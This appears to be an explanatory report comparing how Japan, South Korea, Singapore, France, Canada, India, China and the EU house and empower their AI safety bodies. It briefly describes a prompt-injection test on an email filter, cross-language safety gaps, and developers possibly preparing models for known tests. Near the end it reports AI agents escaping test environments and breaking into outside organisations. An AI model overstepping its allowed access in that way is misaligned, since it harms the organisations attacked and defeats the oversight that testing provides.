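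The Cabinet Office's timetable is slower than the prime minister's instruction suggests. It provides for 60 people in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, and gives no date for reaching 200. In July the cabinet approved a second Basic Plan. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reported that the plan calls for substantially expanding the institute's capabilities, in cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, because more capable models had increased the danger of cyberattacks. By then J-AISI had merged its six teams into three, one for planning, one for evaluation and research, and one for security.

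The money grew faster than the staff. The government assigned ¥8.8 billion to strengthening the institute in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, compared with ¥380 million a year earlier. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's own comparison with Britain, that is about £44 million. The plans for it include:

- methods for checking the safety of answers in Japanese;
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents;
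- research by AIST, under contract, on robots that work alongside people;
- preparatory work on a testbed for frontier models, agents and robots before their release.

Part of the money will therefore pay for work in other organisations. A supplementary budget is also a one-off addition to the year's spending, so an institute can't safely rely on it to offer permanent jobs. The party committee recognised the problem and asked for regular operating grants from both METI and the Cabinet Office.

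It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute's work, which would bring political direction and funding closer together. That change requires amending the law. At the start of July 2026, the institute's published structure still showed IPA under only METI and the Digital Agency.

Pay is another obstacle. J-AISI reports that limits on civil servants' terms of employment make it hard to recruit during a worldwide shortage of AI specialists, and the party committee asked for salaries above the civil service level. Although J-AISI sits in an agency outside the ministries, it is still bound by the state's pay rules, whereas arm's-length bodies in Britain can compete for researchers to some extent.

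### Officials on loan

Japan is trying to reach 60 staff partly through secondment, in which employees work for another organisation for a fixed time and then return. From mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend J-AISI a provisional total of 13 people. It expected mostly mid-ranking officials, who would arrive between April and July and stay for one or two years. If all 13 came and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and would still need to hire 16.

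Under the plan, five of the officials would work on data quality, certification, and safety guidelines for fields such as health care, finance and education. Three would handle security and defence matters, and three would deal with planning, contracts, personnel and relations with ministries and companies. One would look after foreign partners, and one would survey how people in Japan use AI. None of these jobs consists mainly of testing models, and the institute is recruiting researchers and engineers separately for that work.

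A health ministry official on loan can tell the institute which rules already apply to medical software and whom to call about a draft guideline. An outside researcher might need months to learn this. Borrowing officials is also fast, since they already have a government salary and don't have to turn down an offer from an AI company. When the posting ends, the official takes some knowledge of AI back to the ministry. The party committee wanted this effect, arguing that every ministry needs its own AI safety experts and should therefore send people, with several from each ministry that deals with digital policy.

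Critics of secondment say that it improves coordination but leaves an institute with less lasting expertise. The dates in the Japanese plan partly support this. An official who starts a two-year term in July 2026 will leave in the summer of 2028, before the end of the period in which the Cabinet Office wants the institute to be running its own tests. One who stays a single year may leave soon after learning the work, and a successor will have to start again. Officials who expect to return to a ministry also have a reason to keep its interests in mind.

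Still, the loss mainly affects guidelines and administration, where a ministry can send a replacement with similar experience. It would be much more serious if the people who build and run the tests also left every two years. That can happen without secondment, as with the 24-month contract for the UK institute's Head of Testing. Whether the Japanese institute keeps its technical knowledge will depend on the terms it offers its researchers, and the Cabinet Office's draft mentions making work there a step in a research career.

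J-AISI's experience so far suggests that people from many organisations don't coordinate simply because they share an office. The institute already had a council of ministries, five partner organisations and staff with second jobs elsewhere when the Cabinet Office held consultations in March 2026, yet participants still asked for a regular forum where the partners could talk frankly. One was concerned that there was nowhere to discuss Japan's position in international work. More officials on loan may help, but the effects of the 2026 postings won't be clear until at least one group has completed its term.

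### South Korea: a research affiliate with a law behind it

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute (some English sources call it the AI Safety Research Institute) in November 2024 as an affiliate of ETRI, a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed at the launch that the institute was not a regulator and said it would help Korean AI companies expand abroad. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, he promised to share solutions so that safety rules would not become an obstacle.

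On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research organisations formed a consortium around the institute, and each offered a contribution. A research host suits this arrangement because ETRI's engineers already work with companies and universities as fellow researchers and, like NIST's staff, have no power to fine them. But the consortium's members also have an interest in tests that their products can pass.

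The newspaper also reported that observers thought the institute was short of staff, particularly for international cooperation, and linked this to its status as an ETRI affiliate. The link is plausible, because a laboratory has more use for engineers than for people who negotiate with foreign governments. But the observers were judging the institute in its first weeks, when a new institute in a ministry might have had the same shortage.

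The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the AI Safety Institute opened, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, describes three areas the act covers: "high-impact" AI, safety duties for the most powerful models, and transparency about AI-generated content. In the amended text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Article 12 deals with the AI Safety Institute. It directly follows an article on an AI Policy Center, in a chapter on promoting the sound development of AI and creating a foundation for trust.

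The Act makes the institute a specialised body for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the institute's tasks are to research and analyse safety risks and to cooperate with others on them, and the science minister's job is to "establish, designate, or operate" such an institute. On that reading, the law ensures that an institute exists but does not tie it to ETRI, so a later minister could choose another host.

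Even so, the Korean institute has the statutory basis that the US centre lacks. A minister who wanted to abolish it entirely would have to contend with an act of parliament. The Act does less to ensure that the institute does its work well, because it lists tasks without guaranteeing the researchers or computers to carry them out. The Stimson Center judged that the government's preparations in 2025 to implement the law were insufficient, although the institute was already open.

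The science ministry, not the institute, issues orders and penalties. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains that companies can be fined if they disobey corrective orders or refuse government inspections. The ministry has said it will wait a year before imposing any fines. The institute's tasks include evaluation, and its findings may help the ministry decide when to act. Kim can therefore truthfully tell companies that his institute does not regulate them, although it is part of the regulatory system.

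In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American think tank that focuses on innovation policy, proposed amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems after their release. The institute would test models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF objected to the Act's use of computing power to decide which models need special safety measures, because a model trained with a lot of computing power is not necessarily dangerous. It preferred oversight based on how systems perform in real use.

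The proposal would give the institute more influence, since a ministry would find it hard to ignore a published test showing that a hospital's AI system fails on elderly patients. It would also change the institute's relations with the companies in its consortium, which could no longer treat its tests purely as help. ITIF made the proposal as part of a wider argument for replacing paperwork with measurements of performance. A reader who thinks companies should also document their risks in advance could support the tests without accepting that wider argument.

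### Singapore: a university centre and a government agency

In May 2024, Singapore's government designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the national AI safety institute. The centre had operated since June 2022. IMDA, the agency that oversees the digital and media industries, announced the decision and is the centre's parent agency.

The centre began with a grant of S$50 million, or about US$37 million. In 2024, CFG could not establish how much of it was left when the centre took on its new role. Because the grant was meant to fund several years of research on digital trust in general, it is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on advanced AI safety.

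In 2024 the institute worked on testing and evaluating models, designing and deploying them safely, and what it calls content assurance, the ability to tell where content came from and how AI helped make it. These are research problems that an academic group can pursue for years. Developing a way to mark AI-generated pictures so that the mark survives cropping, for example, requires mathematicians and repeated experiments more than a minister's attention.

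IMDA is responsible for policy and can use the research when it advises companies or deals with other governments. The AI Verify Foundation, which CFG lists beside IMDA above the centre, gives the Singaporean system some extra flexibility. IMDA also organises practical testing, so the boundary between research and policy is not strict. J-AISI took part again in the agency's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge in January 2026 and brought Japanese security companies. A government agency can invite foreign institutes and companies to such an event more easily than a university laboratory can.

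In June 2025, after a joint test with other countries, the Singaporean institute published on its website a detailed report on how to evaluate language models in different languages. Testers who work only in English can miss a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Malay. The topic suits the institute's university host because Singapore has four official languages, so the university can find researchers and students who notice such differences. The report was a joint product, so it is weaker evidence of what the university's own staff can do.

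Experts disagreed about how much the designation changed. CFG argued that an existing organisation could move quickly, because Singapore's had already red-teamed a frontier model while the EU AI Office was still filling senior posts. It attributed this head start to AI governance work that began in 2019. Araujo and colleagues found too little public information to say whether the centre had become an institute like the British or American ones. CFG also noted that the centre had a wider scope than most such bodies and had to balance safety against promoting innovation.

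### Technical depth and political influence

J-AISI has a regular role in Japanese policy but limited technical depth of its own, almost the reverse of what many people expect from an AI safety body with a research host. It has mostly borrowed technical results from Japan's national laboratories, with which it has partnership agreements but no authority to direct their work. In policy, it and METI jointly run the secretariat of the study group for Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. The guidelines are the government's main advice to companies on managing AI, although the ministries issue them and companies follow them voluntarily.

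The prime minister's instruction of December 2025 is weak evidence that J-AISI has influence. Takaichi paid attention to the institute because she wanted it to become a different kind of body, and there is no sign that its test results had persuaded her. The council of ministries connects J-AISI to most of the government, but it also sets the policies under which the institute works, and J-AISI has few findings of its own to report to the council.

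South Korea's legal structure fits the expected pattern better. The institute studies and evaluates, while the ministry writes the detailed rules, inspects and punishes. Whether the institute's influence is weak in practice will depend on what officials do with its advice once the period without fines ends in 2027. ETRI's engineers are a technical resource, but the institute may not be able to use them freely, since Japan's institute had expertise close at hand for two years and could not direct it.

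Singapore has the clearest separation between research and policy, and this can work well if IMDA takes an interest. Because Singapore is small and has one responsible agency, researchers there have fewer ministries to persuade than in Japan. But the university's researchers depend heavily on that agency. If IMDA prefers to promote a new AI service and ignores a study of the service's risks, the researchers can publish the study but have no second route into government like the one J-AISI's council provides.

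Research hosts also have difficulty handling classified work. Academics advance their careers by publishing, and universities employ and teach people from many countries, so a campus is poorly suited to tests that draw on classified knowledge of pathogens or cyber weapons. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to use Japan's security clearance system and to work with the defence ministry, the police and the national cybersecurity office. An agency with a long record in computer security can adapt to such rules more easily than a university. But the people it borrows from laboratories and companies would also need clearance, and some may prefer work they can publish.

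## Spread over several bodies: France, Canada, India and China

Japan's institute works with five research and technology organisations but has its own secretariat inside a single agency. France, Canada and India built their institutes mainly out of existing organisations. In this distributed design, a small coordinating office sets the direction, and those organisations do the work with their own staff and budgets. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) places China's body in the same group and contrasts it with the British and American institutes, which governments set up as new organisations.

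An institute with a single host can resemble a distributed body when it brings in outside help. Australia's institute relies on the national science agency for part of its testing, and Japan's published a tool that contractors had built. Both would still have a team if their partners left, but if the four members of the French institute withdrew, two steering offices and a work plan would remain. The structure also affects who answers for mistakes. Japan's institute put its own name on the contractors' tool and has to defend it, whereas in a distributed body the member that ran a test may be the only one able to explain the result.

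| | France | Canada | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | November 2024 | Announced January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Coordinator | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Federal industry department | IndiaAI, in the electronics and IT ministry | Unclear; contact address at Tsinghua University |
| Who does the work | Four public organisations | National Research Council, and researchers funded through CIFAR | Partner institutions and funded projects | Member institutions, each on its own account |
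| Known funding | No separate figure known | C$50 million over five years | No separate figure known | No separate budget visible in June 2025 |

### France: two steering offices and four members

In 2024 France's nearest equivalent to a national institute was a partnership between Inria, the computer science institute, and the metrology laboratory LNE. On 31 January 2025, ten days before hosting a global AI summit in Paris, the government launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). According to the official announcement, reprinted in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, INESIA is to bring existing organisations together without becoming a legal entity itself. LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) predicted that it would issue mainly advisory opinions.

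Two offices steer the institute. One is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which acts on behalf of the prime minister and prepares the defence councils where the president and senior ministers settle questions such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. President Macron devoted one of these councils entirely to AI in October 2026, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. The other office is the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE). So a security office and an office that wants French companies to adopt AI have to agree on the institute's work.

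INESIA to some extent gives a common name to working relationships that already existed. Its two steering offices, the SGDSN and the DGE, each brought in an organisation they already helped run. The SGDSN is the parent of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and the DGE handles the administration and finances of PEReN, which provides expertise on digital regulation to several ministries. The other two members, Inria and LNE, had signed their own agreement on AI evaluation days after the Seoul summit.

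The members have different expertise. LNE specialises in measurement, and LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. Much of that experience predates today's frontier models, so it is better evidence of the laboratory's grasp of test design than of its ability to judge whether a new model could help build a weapon. Inria contributes academic research on how to evaluate models, and PEReN has recently worked on evaluating AI risks.

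ANSSI contributes its knowledge of cyberattacks. Since 2025 it has led SEPIA, a project on the security of products that use AI, with Inria, LNE, licensed security laboratories and the defence ministry's AI agency. The partners are listing known attacks and remedies, and they plan to develop evaluations and penetration tests for outside auditors to carry out. For example, an auditor testing an email filter based on a language model might hide an instruction in a message to see whether the filter obeys it and lets the message through. This work helps protect AI products from attackers, but finding out what a frontier model would enable an attacker to do requires other tests.

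For the Paris summit, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise based on an analysis of cyber risks to AI systems. It had prepared the analysis with INESIA's other three members, and 19 countries signed it (ANSSI, 2025). The summit opened ten days after INESIA's launch, so the members must have done most of this work before the institute existed. They evidently did not need the institute to work together on a subject that suited them all.

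A programme for the institute itself took another year. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* describes the plan for 2026 and 2027, which has 11 projects in three areas and a set of shared activities:

- To support regulation, INESIA will give evaluation tools to the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act. ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum, the state service that watches for foreign interference online, will build an open library for checking how well detectors recognise AI-generated text, images, sound and video.
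- On systemic risks, the members will select research, compare ways of reducing risks and assemble test data. They want a counterweight to developers' own analyses, and they plan similar work on AI agents.
- On performance and reliability, they will organise open challenges for French and foreign teams.
- The shared activities include a common technical base for evaluations, made up of computers, software, data sets and test scripts.

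The last item matters most for the design, because it would give four separate organisations a common way of testing. LeMagIT noted that the government had set no public dates for the main results. Without them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a member is late, and members have no public deadlines to weigh against their other work.

INESIA's cost is also hard to establish. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, reported €318 million for the SGDSN in 2026, a rise of €23 million. That sum covers the whole secretariat, including ANSSI, and most of it is unrelated to testing AI models. Inria and LNE have their own budgets. When an ANSSI engineer spends a month on SEPIA, INESIA pays nothing, but ANSSI loses a month of her time for other work.

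The federation has given France a way to deal with foreign counterparts. On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments agreed that their bodies for evaluating advanced models would cooperate more closely, and promised to strengthen the expertise available to the EU AI Office. The joint declaration included no projects or money, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). By late 2026 the best documented results of the French design were such agreements, a plan, and work that individual members might well have done without it.

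### Canada: following the C$50 million

Canada divided its institute by type of research, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, leads the institute. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research organisation, runs a government-directed programme on priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR, a research charity that already managed Canada's national AI strategy, funds researchers across the country.

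The division lets the government ask for specific work without dictating to academics. A minister can ask the NRC directly whether AI agents could break into the tax agency's network. Academics can apply to CIFAR with their own ideas, without waiting for a government request, as a professor might who thinks current methods of training models to be honest are mistaken.

Of the C$50 million, C$27 million goes to CIFAR. That leaves C$23 million for the rest of the institute, including the NRC's programme and the department's coordinating work. CIFAR's share is easier to follow because it announces its grants:

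| Date | CIFAR's awards | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten one-year projects | C$100,000 each |
| Whole of 2025 | 12 projects | C$2.4 million |
| February 2026 | Four alignment projects | C$1 million in all, up to C$165,000 a year each |

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten grants from June 2025, each of which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) counts 12 projects for the year. If the ten are among them, the other two shared about C$1.4 million. Including the alignment awards, CIFAR had committed C$3.4 million, about an eighth of its money, by February 2026, 15 months after the institute's launch. That is a measured pace for a programme meant to last several years, but slow compared with the release of new models.

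The alignment awards also tie Canadian research to British plans, because they belong to an international fund that the UK institute leads (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Amii, the national AI institute in Alberta, won two of the four projects, led by Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang (Amii, 2026). Canada gets access to a larger research effort than it could finance alone, and its researchers work on problems that fit a programme led from London.

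A council of experts guides CIFAR's choices. Its members come from CIFAR, the NRC and Canada's three national AI institutes, so the government-directed and academic programmes have at least one regular point of contact. CIFAR says the council meets monthly by video call and its members receive a small annual honorarium. Such a group can judge proposals well, but it could not run a laboratory or decide overnight what to do about a dangerous test result, and was not designed to.

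Before the launch, some Canadians had hoped for a stronger body. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* warned that the UK institute's reliance on voluntary access had produced little cooperation from companies. It suggested that Canada's institute could eventually compel developers to hand over models or block unsafe ones before release. It also said that an institute inside a single department would have too little reach, and recommended partnerships across government. Ottawa adopted the idea of partnerships but did not grant the powers. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* describes a body that funds research and informs policy but has no regulatory authority.

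In iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, Catherine Régis, one of the two directors of CIFAR's programme, said that governments' turn from safety to adoption worried her, but that Canada could use its strength in research as soft power. Canada has unusual standing in the field, partly because Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, works in Montreal. Still, the grants mostly fund papers and the training of researchers. Those will be valuable if today's methods of controlling AI turn out to be inadequate, but they won't help a minister judge whether a model due for release next month is safe.

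### India: a hub that hands out the work

India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the government launched in March 2024 to develop AI and spread its use. IndiaAI, the division of the electronics and IT ministry that runs the mission, is incubating the institute under the mission's "Safe and Trusted" strand. The mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, according to Tech Observer. Most of its strands cover other work, such as providing computing power and building Indian models, so the total does not show how much the institute can spend.

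The government calls the design "hub and spoke". The institute is the hub, and each partner sets up a dedicated unit, called a cell, to do its share of the work. IndiaAI invited applications on 9 May 2025 and extended the deadline from June to July. Universities, research institutes, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure. Each could submit only one proposal, though joint applications were welcome if the roles were clear.

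The institute assigns tasks based on each partner's expertise and the areas it offered to cover, and can change them after selection as needs change. For example, it could ask a university in Chennai to write safety tests in Tamil and a start-up in Pune to build software that scores the answers. If cloned voices then became a common tool for fraud, it could move the start-up to that problem instead. On paper, this is the clearest line of responsibility in any of the four countries, because one office divides the work. Whether it works that way in practice depends on how much a university will rearrange its research for an institute that pays for only part of it.

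Indian officials attribute the agenda to the country's diversity. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says the institute's research will use Indian data sets and reflect India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic conditions. This reasoning is sound as far as testing goes. As in Singapore, a safeguard that works in English may fail in a local language, and a foreign developer has little reason to check. A recruitment system may treat surnames as a clue to caste, a bias that a test written in California would probably miss. The UK institute is unlikely to look for these failures if Indian institutions don't.

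The projects fit this agenda. IndiaAI chose eight in a first round. Rajya Sabha (2024), a written government answer to the upper house of parliament, lists themes including bias, privacy, algorithm auditing and "machine unlearning" (making a model forget part of what it learned). In the second round, IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals and selected five, according to Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. ETV Bharat (2025) reports that these five deal with real-time deepfake detection, forensic analysis, bias and tools for evaluating generative AI.

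About one proposal in 80 succeeded, so India has more organisations willing to do this work than it has funded. But the second round opened in December 2024, a month before the minister announced the institute, and it was separate from the call for partners. The 13 projects are therefore evidence of what the IndiaAI Mission can commission, but little evidence of how well the cells work together.

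The emphasis on present harms leaves less capacity to study whether advanced AI might be hard to keep under control. Singer and colleagues point out that neither India nor France mentioned this possibility when announcing their institutes. India's mandate does include preparing for "next-generation AI systems", and a country can reasonably begin with the frauds and biases that its citizens already face. But a partner chosen for its skill with deepfakes would have to hire different people to test whether an AI agent evades supervision. India is also not listed as a member of the Network, and membership would have made it easier to borrow such methods.

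### China: representation without a clear owner

The China AI Safety and Development Association first appeared publicly in February 2025, around the Paris summit. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but had not joined the Network, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as an attempt to join international discussions on AI safety. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, called it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere.

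The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together universities, government-backed research centres and institutes under the industry ministry. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the Chinese name uses the word "network" rather than "association". The Chinese name also puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

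In June 2025, four months after the launch, those researchers found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. The association had a website that seemed to exist only in English, and an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. It mainly represented China in international discussions and, to a lesser extent, advised the government. It may have since acquired an office or a clearer status.

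All four parts of placement are hard to determine for China's association. Tsinghua appears to be the host but is not known to employ anyone for the association. Fu said that the association was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not tell which part of the government provided the support. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency. No published decree or reporting line shows which part it was. The usual distinction between academic and official bodies is also less useful in China, where university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and professors often advise the leadership.

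The association is also hard to classify as an AI safety body, because it has some kind of state support but does not test models itself. Among its members, the Beijing and Shanghai institutes and the academy under the industry ministry have evaluated models for outputs ranging from content the government considers harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. In mid-2025, the main activities of an AI safety body were thus spread across different organisations in China, and a separate association represented them abroad.

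During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's national institute, and some put up websites that claimed the role. Forming an association with room for all of them spared the government from choosing one. The association also gave an international role to people who had publicly warned of catastrophic risks, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

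The same vagueness makes it difficult for foreign governments to reach agreements with China. If a government wanted to test a new DeepSeek model jointly with China before release, the association's experts could discuss methods and would probably know whom to call. But nothing on the public record suggests that they could promise access to the model or commit a ministry to act on the result. An unclear status can also be useful, because professors can keep talking when relations between governments are bad. Legal obstacles remain, though. The United States has placed the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it and complicates technical cooperation regardless of who represents China.

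In the most practical cooperation that Singer and colleagues mention, Singapore worked on red-teaming with a member of the association, the Beijing Academy, rather than the association itself. Similarly, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides, not through the association. President Xi and the party's leadership spoke of "unprecedented" risks from AI at a study session in April 2025. The association's experts may have influenced that, but they had been making the argument for years before the association existed.

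### What the design saves

Distributed bodies can be announced quickly, but the record doesn't support the usual claim that they also start work quickly. INESIA needed about a year to produce a programme. Canada took seven months to award its first grants. India's minister announced the institute in January 2025, and the deadline for partners to apply came in July. The UK institute, by contrast, said it had begun pre-deployment tests about three months after its launch. The comparison is unfair to the others because the UK institute had inherited a taskforce, a large budget and a prime minister's attention, but it does suggest that existing organisations aren't automatically faster than a new team.

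The claim about expertise is stronger. A new institute could not have gained LNE's 15 years of testing experience or ANSSI's knowledge of attacks by hiring. Specialists who stay with their old employer also keep their colleagues, laboratories and career prospects, which matters where governments can't match what AI companies pay. If a government loses interest in AI safety and the federation ends, ANSSI and LNE will still exist and keep their knowledge.

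Spreading the work over several bodies looks cheaper than it is. Canada's average of C$10 million a year is a small fraction of the UK institute's £60 million, but universities pay the salaries of the professors who lead CIFAR's projects, and French ministries pay INESIA's engineers from other budgets. This arrangement saves money where the work overlaps with what the organisations would have done anyway. Otherwise, someone has to give up other work or pay for the addition, and a coordinator with little money of its own is in a weak position to insist that they do.

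### Who tests the next model?

Suppose a developer releases a model that writes convincing fake news reports and also finds flaws in hospital software. In France, PEReN has a claim to study the fake reports and ANSSI to study the flaws. LNE could design the measurements, and Inria might want to publish the method. The SGDSN may prefer to keep the result secret while hospitals repair their systems. The DGE may worry about the effect on a French company that builds on the model. The prime minister can settle such a dispute, but only after someone notices it. If each member assumes that another is testing the model, it goes untested even though no member has clearly failed to do its job.

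Canada has the opposite difficulty, because its published division of labour covers research programmes that overlap little and does not assign anyone to examine a particular new model at short notice. The NRC is the obvious candidate because it takes direction from the government. India's rules do let the institute assign this task, but the cell with the right skills may be part of a company that competes with the developer.

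Separate teams can also give the government conflicting results, because scores depend on details such as the number of attempts a model gets. The shared software and data in INESIA's plan should reduce this problem, but they would not create a team that works together every day and learns how frontier models behave. The UK institute has been able to build such a team since 2023.

Access to unreleased models is probably the hardest part. Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, said in autumn 2026, a year and a half after INESIA's launch, that evaluation would remain a utopia as long as developers withheld information such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau"*, he argued that France still needed its own test methods so that developers would find it worthwhile to talk to French evaluators.

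Nationality accounts for part of this. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that American restrictions barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos model for most of June 2026. A different host in Paris or Ottawa would not have changed that. But Anthropic's documentation credits the UK institute, which is also foreign, with finding vulnerabilities in Mythos, so being outside the United States does not rule out close cooperation.

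A distributed design also makes it harder for developers to trust the body with unreleased models, because they want to know exactly who will see them. One team with one set of security rules is easier to trust than four organisations, or than a group of universities and start-ups whose members want to publish or sell what they learn. France could get round this by having ANSSI, which is used to handling secrets, do the most sensitive work and share only general conclusions with the other members. But France would then be relying on one host, and LNE's measurement experts and Inria's researchers would have to judge a test they had not seen.

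## Inside a regulator: the European Union

The French, Canadian and Indian institutes have to ask developers for access to their models, but the European AI Office can demand it. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to require documents from a company, test its models and order it to reduce a risk, and the European Commission can fine companies that refuse. In its first four months with these powers, the office is publicly known to have used only the mildest, the request for information.

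### An office without a legal identity of its own

The AI Office is a directorate of DG Connect, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. Under the AI Act's definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, every reference to the office means the Commission, so the office's decisions are formally the Commission's. The office therefore has less distance from its political leaders than an arm's-length regulator such as Ofcom does. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and wants Europe to build competitive AI.

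The European Commission lists six units in the office. Four deal mainly with research, innovation and uses of AI, so the office both promotes and oversees AI, as DSIT did in Britain. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles the law as a whole. Only the AI Safety unit resembles a national institute, since it examines how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. CFG found the unit's top post empty in 2024. The post was vacant for about 18 months before the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

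The safety unit's findings can lead to enforcement, unlike those of a body that only tests and advises. Suppose testers find that a model gives a novice working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The UK institute can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it cannot make either of them act. If the AI Office's testers find the same thing, their colleagues can put the result in a case file and require the developer to add a safeguard. The developer knows this from the start, so it has a reason to consult its lawyers before its engineers answer any questions.

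### What the AI Act allows

Since August 2025, the Act has required all providers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. For the first year, the office could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The office has been able to use all four powers in the table since 2 August 2026.

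| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Require documents and other evidence of compliance | Requests to at least 30 or so companies |
| Evaluate | 92 | Test a model itself or appoint experts to do so | None |
| Order measures | 93 | Require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
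| Fine | 101 | Impose a penalty for breaking the rules or refusing access | None |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The office can begin testing when a company's answers to its questions are insufficient. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It then sends the company a request that states the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for failing to provide access, as the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out.

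The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows this access to cover a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure it runs on, and to match the access of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the tests, so that the developer can't read the questions and prepare the model for them next time.

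Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, lets it see the evidence and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can test a model without first opening a case. It can also keep a model off the market before opening one if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

### Four months of questions

The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he was well placed to see the letters. He describes supervision before August as "very cooperative".

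Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that one set of requests, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. Another, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies (Mondaq reports more than 30). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The safety requests asked how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright requests went to companies that had stayed out of such talks. Even under the new powers,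 therefore, a company that talks to the office early may avoid a formal demand.

The office faced a harder case over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before its powers took effect, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Financial Express.

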